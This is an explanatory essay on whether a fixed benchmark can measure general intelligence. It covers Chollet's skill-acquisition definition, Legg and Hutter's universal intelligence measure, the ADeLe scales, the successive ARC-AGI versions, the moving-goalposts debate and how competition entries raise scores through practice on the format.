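# Can a fixed benchmark measure general intelligence?

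## Chollet's argument that skill at known tasks is not intelligence

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks measure something narrow, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. A few aim to measure general intelligence, roughly the ability to cope with a very wide range of problems, and researchers disagree about whether one unchanging benchmark can do that. Some think any fixed test stops being useful once developers know it, so new ones are always needed. Others think researchers can't measure progress with a test that keeps changing.

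The word "fixed" is ambiguous because a test can keep the same items (the single questions or puzzles), the same task format (the kind of problem that all the items share), or the same construct (the quality that its makers want to measure). In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. A publisher could draw new patterns every year and keep the missing-piece layout, which would change the items but not the format. Or the publisher could switch to word problems and still aim to measure reasoning ability, which would change the format but keep the construct.

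A test's items, format and construct need renewing at different times. Items need replacing as soon as they leak. A format lasts longer, until developers work out how to practise for it. A construct can stay the same indefinitely, unless people change their minds about what intelligence is.

### Skill, and how a system came by it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the best-known case against trusting scores on familiar tasks. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, relied heavily on the example of chess. In the 1970s many people thought chess encompassed all of rational thought, and the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things it involves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor what they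 had learned could be applied to anything except similar board games.

Newell was right about people, because nobody is born knowing chess, and a person who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. Deep Blue relied on its engineers' knowledge and a great deal of search, so it never needed that general ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself requires learning a broad range of new skills. He wants to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and experience.

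Developers can "buy" a score, in Chollet's word, with either built-in knowledge or training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table could master any video game by matching each new situation to the nearest one in its records and repeating the stored response, though it would barely generalize. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were closer to such a table than their makers admitted. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters.

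Chollet ranks systems by how widely they generalize. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position doesn't generalize at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain for it. A classifier that sorts new cat photos after training on many others shows local generalization. Broad generalization covers a category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers didn't foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he attributed it only to humans and possibly some other animals.

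A task can also be new to the system without being new to the people who built it. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. But Evans knew how such puzzles work and had coded the solution into the program, so the test measured Evans's ability rather than the program's. Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalization for success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen before, and he thinks a test of general intelligence has to measure this.

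Chollet wants to test systems on tasks that their developers could not have prepared for. Some game benchmarks, such as CoinRun, test a system on levels it has never played, but he counts this as local generalization because the developers know the generator that produces the levels. He would rather take a system that has learned Dota 2 and see how quickly it picks up League of Legends. He accepts new items in a known format only if they differ so much from each other that knowing the format helps little, and he says that a benchmark of this sort needs a constant supply of substantially new tasks. Adding more known tasks to a benchmark does not solve the problem, because developers can prepare for those too.

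### The formula

Chollet also gives the definition in mathematical form. In simplified form, with some of the weights left out, it looks like this:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks in the scope of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The scope is the set of tasks somebody has decided to care about, each with an assigned value. Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving a task.

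Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest program that works at test time that someone would still have to write if they already had the system in its starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. If that training program also works at test time, the difficulty is zero. In Chollet's toy example, the training data are two points on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on a test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

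Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already contains, so they also lie between 0 and 1. Experience is the sum of the relevant new information that training offers at each step. It is measured in the same units, with the length of the shortest solution as 1, but it can go well above 1 because a slow learner may need the same information many times.

Suppose two systems reach the same score on the same task, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first used 10 units of priors plus experience and the second used 100, nearly all of it experience, since priors can't exceed 1. Leaving out the equal skill terms, the first gets 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the second gets 0.5/100 = 0.005. The first system rates ten times higher, though a leaderboard of task scores would show a tie.

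Nobody can calculate this formula for a real system. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the length of the shortest program that does some job, and no general procedure can compute that length. The calculation also requires knowing every course of training that could have led the system to a solution, and the probability of each, for every task in a scope that may be infinite. Chollet admits that fully quantifying even the priors is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. The formula is better read as advice to test designers to state what knowledge the test assumes, limit practice, and keep the tasks new. Chollet followed this advice in his ARC puzzles, but did not quantify the generalization difficulty of any of them.

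### The argument, premise by premise

Without the mathematics, the argument is short:

1. General intelligence is the ability to master the unanticipated.
2. Developers anticipate a benchmark that they know.
3. Developers can buy performance on what they anticipate, with built-in knowledge or with data.

It follows that a high score on a known benchmark need not show general intelligence. The high scorer may still be intelligent, though people sometimes take the argument to rule that out.

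Many people would dispute the opening premise, which defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet himself says this isn't the "one true" definition and that he chose it to be useful. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about such measures, grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) differs more sharply, since it leaves out efficiency altogether. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

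The rat objection is weaker than it looks, because it concerns computing resources and Chollet's formula counts information. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards efficient use of information to a degree, since an agent that learns quickly from data scores higher on it. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat what a system starts with. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't care if a machine that succeeded everywhere turned out to be an absurdly large table of stored answers. Chollet's formula would give that machine a score near zero, because it had the answers from the beginning. Which view is right probably depends on what one wants to know. Chollet concedes that skill is the correct measure when the task is the end goal, so someone who needs a chess machine should test it on chess. His definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle tasks that nobody has thought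 of yet.

The premise that developers anticipate a known benchmark looks weaker if the test items are kept secret, as in the private set of puzzles Chollet himself uses. Developers then know roughly what the test looks like, but not the specific items. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs his benchmarks, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how developers can still prepare a model using only the format. They have the model invent new tasks in that format, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked, possibly over millions of tasks. If the secret items resemble the public ones, the model has in effect practised for them. A secret test set therefore makes a benchmark harder to anticipate, but developers can still anticipate it to some degree.

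Developers can buy performance, but it doesn't follow that they did, or that buying it was the easier option. If a benchmark's tasks are varied enough, writing or training a special trick for each may take more work than building one system that handles them all, and a high score is then decent evidence of generality. Chollet relies on something like this when he says that the variety of his puzzles makes hard-coded solutions impractical. But he also says his hopes for his benchmark may turn out to be as wrong as Newell's were for chess. Newell expected that programs would win through general abilities, but they won through search. How much a score shows therefore depends on how hard the shortcut is compared with building a general system, and that can change as computing and data get cheaper, even if the test stays the same.

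### Fixing a distribution instead of a list

There is an older proposal that would avoid rewriting tests altogether. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that nobody would have to change as technology changed. They summed up dozens of definitions in one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then took "wide range" about as far as it can go:

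$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and takes actions. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment in E, but simple ones dominate it because each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

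Deep Blue scores very poorly on this measure because it excels only at chess, which has a small weight, and fails in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation.

This is a different idea of a fixed test. The construct and the distribution of tasks stay the same, but a tester could draw new environments every time. Knowing the distribution doesn't help a developer much, since preparing for it means preparing for everything computable.

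K is not computable, so the score isn't either. Any practical version has to replace K with something tractable and use a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward.

The word "shortest" raises a deeper problem, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. The measure therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised universal computer that determines what counts as short. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect can be drastic, even for AIXI, the theoretical agent that by construction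 gets the top score. The paper defines an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward for ever and any other first action brings full reward for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI's score drops to nearly zero, while any agent that starts differently scores nearly one. The paper also proves that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes.

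These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they simulate each other, but no such ranking exists. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still requires choosing the standard machine. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility. The weighting also has outside critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify favouring simple worlds.

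Chollet objects to measuring intelligence on a single absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person does well at running, swimming and basketball, but would be useless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding short routes between points on a map but remarkably bad at finding the longest one. He would therefore measure human-like intelligence over tasks that matter to humans, and state that scope explicitly. Legg and Hutter partly support his case when they wonder whether a human would score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms. Both approaches require a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine, the scope of tasks for Chollet and the reference machine for Legg and Hutter, though non-specialists can at least debate the scope.

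### Fixing the scales

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked for more than two decades on a middle way. His C-Test, from the late 1990s, asks for the next letter in sequences such as "a, d, g, j" and grades each item by a computable variant of K that also counts running time. It has given sensible results when taken by people. Chollet objects that one program generates all the items, so a developer who works out that program can beat the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later proposed universal psychometrics, which would extend the methods of human ability testing to any system, including animals and AI agents. Chollet borrows much of this approach, including the use of batteries of tasks to measure broad abilities, but not the single scale for all minds.

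The most developed version for today's language models is ADeLe, presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025). It fixes a set of 18 scales for what an item demands of whoever attempts it, but not the items or their format. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it takes. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper end, although the written levels stop at "5 or above". OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks on these scales. Its ratings correlated with the consensus of five human raters at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

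To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate against the demand level, fit a curve, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on natural science, that level was 4.3, and its average score on the same items was 62%. Adding enough copies of the hardest items would push the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ordinary benchmark score depends on both the model and the choice of items, and this method partly separates the two.

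An item's ratings can also predict whether a model will get it right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on these ratings for each of 15 models. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting of successes from failures, the predictors averaged 0.84 on items like those in training, 0.81 on unseen tasks and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions matched them on familiar material but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the rating scales to pick smaller subsets of items for cheaper testing.

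None of this fully answers Chollet's argument. The items come from published benchmarks, so developers may well have anticipated them, and an ability of 4.3 does not show how much data it took to reach that level. The scale for unusual items helps a little because it rates how likely a task is to have appeared somewhere already, but it does not check what a given model saw in training.

ADeLe also ran short of hard questions from the start. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, got 84% of the whole battery right, and the best models still had a fair success rate at level 5. The scales have no upper limit, but the battery covers only part of their range, so somebody has to keep writing harder items. Zhou and colleagues expect that adding some at level 7 or 8 would barely change the estimates for older models, because those models' curves already predict that they would fail most of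 them.

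## Why ARC-AGI keeps being replaced, and whether that moves the goalposts

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation has since replaced it twice, so people now call the original ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027. To critics, this looks like moving the goalposts, because after machines pass the test, its makers say the real test is a different one. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what was wrong with each version and what its makers had claimed about it before machines passed it.

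### A grid puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, plus one unpaired grid. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle from the 2019 paper, the rule moves a red shape until it touches a blue one.

A solver first has to see the touching red cells as one shape and the blue cells as another. The solver then compares the two grids and sees that the red shape moved while the blue one stayed where it was. If the blue shape is below the red one, "move down" explains the pair. But if another pair has the blue shape on the right, only "move towards blue until they touch" explains both. The solver applies this rule to the remaining grid and draws the answer, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts,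 and the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allow two.

The puzzles assume only core knowledge, which is psychologists' term for concepts that people have at birth or learn very early with little teaching. Solvers need to know that an object persists when it moves or when something covers it, count to about ten, and recognize simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and being inside something. They don't need language or facts about the world. ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI Series* that a test in English would favour people and machines that already know English.

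### ARC-AGI-1 and brute force

The 2019 benchmark had 1,000 puzzles, 800 of them public. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and two people who later tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Chollet thought that no machine learning technique of the time could make progress on them, and OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, scored zero.

The first public competition, also in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search, in which a computer tried combinations of small hand-written grid operations and kept those that reproduced the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that all the teams together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with variations on this method. Pooling the teams' successes overstates how well the method works. Still, a computer could solve nearly half of the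 puzzles by trying enough combinations, which needn't involve much reasoning.

In early 2024 the best score by any method was still around 34%, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Entrants in the 2024 competition raised it to 55.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model passed the Foundation's 85% target, scoring 87.5% with an enormous amount of computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

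Work on a successor had begun in late 2021, long before any of this. Besides the brute-force problem, Chollet and colleagues list the lack of a proper human study, hidden puzzles that seemed harder than the public ones, and the risk that competitors had learned too much from repeated scores on the same private set. Very able people could also solve over 97% of the test without much effort, so it couldn't measure ability above that level.

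### ARC-AGI-2 and the human study

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver has to give each shape the colour of the small rectangle that has the same number of holes.

This time the Foundation tested 407 members of the public, in 90-minute sessions that paid $115 to $150 plus $5 per puzzle solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved all or part of it. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with how well people did, which is decent evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't help with the puzzles.

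The Foundation describes all the puzzles as human-solvable, but people in the study solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. In his post on o3, Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. Some people may, but the study doesn't show that ordinary people do.

AI systems did far worse. In May 2025 the public version of o3, at medium setting, scored 53% on the first benchmark and 3% on the second, where the Foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. Since the format hadn't changed, o3's skill at the old puzzles evidently didn't carry over to deeper ones. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

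By then the Foundation had already moved on, for two reasons. A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information, so the solver never has to explore or work out the goal. The Foundation also believed that developers had trained their models on many ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 to green, as the ARC files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

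### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

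The designers also tried to keep the games from resembling each other. They treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a rough, practical version of the program lengths in Chollet's formula. They made the hidden games deliberately different from the 25 public ones, and harder.

To score an AI on a level, testers divide the human action count by the AI's and square the result. If the human count is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an AI gets little credit for using fewer actions than people. At launch the human count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In April the Foundation changed it to the median player among those who finished the level, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard.

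ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%" and that frontier AI (the strongest models of the day) scores 0.26%. About ten people tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% does not mean that every player finished every game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the counts for the public games range from one that all ten players finished to another that only 2 of 14 did. Across all the public games, which were the easier ones, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

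momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. This is partly right, because the human count excludes players who got stuck, so people score 100% by definition. But the scoring can't explain why the models did so badly. Testers stop an AI at five times the human action count, so a system that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at launch scored 0.5% on the revised scale, so it must have failed to finish almost every level.

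Scores on ARC-AGI-3 soon rose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, at 81.2%. If one accepts the result from the more generous setup, ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

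Faisal reports that the Foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to target what it calls the invention gap. The new tasks are meant to require new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones.

### When the replacing would stop

Chollet's stopping rule, given in the December 2024 post on o3, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI any more. The Foundation now says the whole series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and accepts that this gap is a moving target by definition. On this view, a low score shows that a gap exists, but no single version could certify general intelligence, because a high score shows only that the gap measured by that version has closed.

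One difficulty with the rule is that failing to find a gap between what people and machines can do doesn't prove that none exists. The designers might run out of ideas in 2028, and someone else might find a new gap in 2029. To use the rule, the Foundation would have to specify who must try to find a gap, for how long, and how large a gap counts.

The rule would also have to specify which differences between people and AI count. If AI outperformed people at everything except some visual tasks, designers could keep making picture puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the rule would never be met.

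A weakness in vision would matter a lot to somebody buying a robot, but it is less clear that it matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. We don't usually consider people with poor eyesight less intelligent because they struggle with picture puzzles. The rule would fit his definition better if it covered only tasks that AI still fails after the designers have ruled out perception as the cause. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to do something like this by making reasoning the hard part. They argue that models can read the grids well enough, because one model's score on a game rose from 0% to 97.1% once researchers gave it a hand-made strategy.

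ARC-AGI's tasks are meant to be easy for people, but human scores have been lower on each new version. Two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a broad sample got 66% of the grids in ARC-AGI-2 right, and players finished 42% of their attempts at the public games of ARC-AGI-3. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two people tested on ARC-AGI-1 were not typical and finishing a whole game is harder than solving one puzzle. Even so, the designers seem to be having trouble finding tasks that machines fail and most people can do.

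Invention may stretch the word further. Ordinary people invent things in a small way, as when a child makes up the rules of a game or somebody hammers in a nail with a shoe. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for inventions of this size, and most of a random group manages them, it stays within the rule. But most people never have a new idea in science or mathematics. Machines have made a start there, and Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. A test of that kind of invention could still be worth having, but an AI that failed it would be failing where most people do too.

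### The goalposts charge

The complaint is much older than ARC. Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), described how critics greeted each new achievement of computers by saying that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it as a rule, that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and Douglas Hofstadter made a version of it famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). People now call this the AI effect. As an argument it goes roughly like this:

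1. Critics named a task as a sign of intelligence.
2. A machine did the task.
3. The critics dropped it and named a harder one, for no better reason than that a machine had done the first.
4. Nobody can meet a standard that moves whenever somebody meets it, so failing the new task shows nothing about the machine.

The last step claims too much, because models did fail at ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, whatever the Foundation's motives for making it. Most of the dispute is about step 3, and chess is the standard example. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

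He had a good reason, though this looks like a textbook case of moving the goalposts. Chess was a proxy for general ability, and Deep Blue had shown that it was a bad one, so it was sensible after 1997 to stop using it as a test of general intelligence. A machine's success on a test can show that the test is a bad proxy, but only alongside other evidence, such as Deep Blue's uselessness at everything else. Without that requirement, people could explain away any success they liked.

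It is less clear whether the goalposts have moved for the Turing test. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine which could pass for a person in written conversation should count as thinking. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a humanlike character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Many now say that the test only ever measured imitation. Some philosophers said so decades ago, so they haven't moved the goalposts. Ned Block, for example, described a machine in 1981 that would pass by looking up stored replies. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 needs to explain why they changed their mind. They could point out that judges in the same study also picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot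 from the 1960s, over the person 23% of the time, which suggests that a five-minute test is not very demanding.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and colleagues (2026) go further in a comment in *Nature*, arguing that human-level AI is already here by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They point out that no person is good at everything, so a few gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine. This is a strong objection to the stopping rule taken literally, since one gap would then be enough to disqualify a machine. It is weaker against Chollet's definition, because doing well at many things doesn't show how much training it took.

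The Foundation can also argue that passing its test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as drivers must pass an eye test that doesn't show whether they drive well. In the spring of 2026 it called its human data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. It can, without contradicting itself, say that and then deny a few months later that a near-perfect score proves AGI, provided it didn't suggest beforehand that a pass would be enough.

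### What they said before the result

A fair way to check whether the goalposts moved is to compare what a test's makers said before a machine passed it with what they said afterwards. Chollet's record on this is fairly good. In a section of his 2019 paper on ARC's weaknesses, he warned that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and he planned competitions to find them. He admitted that the puzzles might not capture core knowledge correctly, and that nobody had shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test. He also found the all-or-nothing scoring too crude, and proposed letting solvers interact with a task and counting how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, which came seven years later, is close to that proposal. He expected a human-level ARC solver to handle a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence, but he called this highly speculative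 in the same passage.

The Foundation's publicity in 2024 was much less careful. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) called ARC-AGI the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. That September the Foundation described it on the ARC Prize home page as "the only formal benchmark of AGI" and said that progress towards AGI had stalled. Three months later o3 passed the 85% mark, and Chollet wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI". He added that the Foundation had said so dozens of times that year. None of its claims strictly implied that a pass would mean AGI, but a visitor to the home page could easily have thought so. Outside the Foundation, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already doubted, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), that solving ARC would amount to AGI. She wrote this before any system had come close.

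The charge of moving the goalposts therefore has some merit against the 2024 publicity but little against the 2019 paper. Chollet's stopping rule doesn't justify replacing ARC-AGI-1, because he stated it in the same post that reported o3's score, and the 2019 paper contains nothing like it. The rule does justify replacing later versions, because ARC Prize announced in January 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 was out, that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between people and AI towards zero. The Foundation could avoid most of this argument over ARC-AGI-4 by publishing, before the first scores come in, how many ordinary people can do the tasks and what it will conclude if a machine can do them too.

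## What a high ARC-AGI score shows

By December 2026, machines had scored over 90% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and close to 100% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The developers did not have the hidden items, but some developers had practised for years on other items in the same format. A high score could therefore come from a general ability to learn new things or from skill at the format.

### How specialised entries work

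The program search that won the 2020 competition chained hand-written grid operations, such as "flip", "crop to the largest shape" or "fill the holes", until it found chains that reproduced the examples. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three and 100 million chains of four, so success depends heavily on choosing useful operations and trying promising chains early.

The method still has supporters. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program search without a neural network. It evolves candidate programs, prefers short ones, and uses hand-made pattern detectors to choose what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle.

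Most winners since 2024 have used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. Akyürek and colleagues described the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). If a puzzle has three example pairs, the software makes three practice puzzles by hiding each pair in turn and having the model work it out from the other two. Turning and mirroring the grids in all eight ways makes 24, and swapping colours makes thousands more. The model trains briefly on a selection of these, then answers several turned or mirrored versions of the real puzzle. The software reverses those changes in the answers and chooses the final answer by vote. An 8-billion-parameter model using this method solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

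The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize, trained their model on altered copies in the same way, both before and during the competition. Their software also searched systematically through the answers to which the model assigned a high probability, and chose the one that stayed most probable across the altered versions of the puzzle.

NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, built on the ARChitects' method and added many synthetic puzzles. The team used language models to invent descriptions of new puzzles and write programs that drew the grids, then trained a small model on the results. The model has 4 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, and cost only 20 cents a puzzle to run.

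*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the routine for a later entry based on NVARC's model. The developer first trains the model on 1,920 records from public ARC puzzles, and optionally on synthetic ones. During the 12-hour test, four processors take puzzles from a shared queue and train the model on each in turn. In a trial, test-time training raised the number of real test grids solved from 2 to 3 out of 18, and synthetic puzzles from 2 to 6 out of 30. The trial is too small to show whether the method helps more with synthetic puzzles.

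Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the best paper prize for a method that gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions in a game and lets it search that record with code. The December 2026 winners have released their programs, which run without an internet connection. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

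### Practice before the test and learning during it

Much of this is plainly engineering for the format. A developer who trains a system on rotated and recoloured copies is giving it general knowledge about ARC puzzles, namely that their rules usually still apply after those changes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built. In January 2026, ARC Prize wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on the grid puzzles, while matching human efficiency still needed new ideas. Four teams passed 85% within the year, which fits that assessment.

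Without retraining Gemini 3 Pro, the company Poetiq built software that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the output against the examples and prompts the model for corrections. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq conceded that the solver was specialised but said that the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

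Defenders of these methods reply that Chollet designed the benchmark to reward adapting at test time. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a system has to work out something new however much it has practised. The best example is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. Liao and Gu built some knowledge of grids into the network's design, but it has only 76,000 parameters, starts every puzzle with random weights, and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It still solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

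Both sides are partly right, because most entries combine practice before the test with learning during it. In Chollet's terms, working out a rule from three examples is efficient learning, whereas training on many synthetic puzzles beforehand raises the score through experience. A single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed. CompressARC's 20% may be better evidence of efficient learning than a much higher score from a system that has seen thousands of similar puzzles, although the higher-scoring system is better at ARC.

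In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt studied the same problem in ordinary language models. They distinguish training on the test task from training on leaked answers, which is cheating. A developer might, for example, train a model on plenty of school maths because a popular benchmark contains it. This isn't cheating, but it makes the model look better next to one that never had the practice. The researchers compared dozens of models on a test of general knowledge and a test of school maths. Newer models beat older ones that had used as much computing in training, but this advantage largely vanished when every model was given the same task-specific training before the test.

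If two systems got the same practice puzzles before taking ARC, a remaining difference in their scores would be better evidence of a difference in ability. This would be hard to do with commercial models, because outsiders don't know how much practice those models have already had.

Such practice can raise scores even on a private test set, an effect that ARC Prize's 2025 report calls knowledge-dependent overfitting. Older models overfitted by memorizing particular examples, and testing them on private puzzles revealed it. Private puzzles don't reveal overfitting in a reasoning model in the same way, because the model can adapt what it learned from the public puzzles to similar private ones. This is a good reason to discount high scores, but the Foundation can't tell how many points the effect added on the grid puzzles.

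### The dispute over o3

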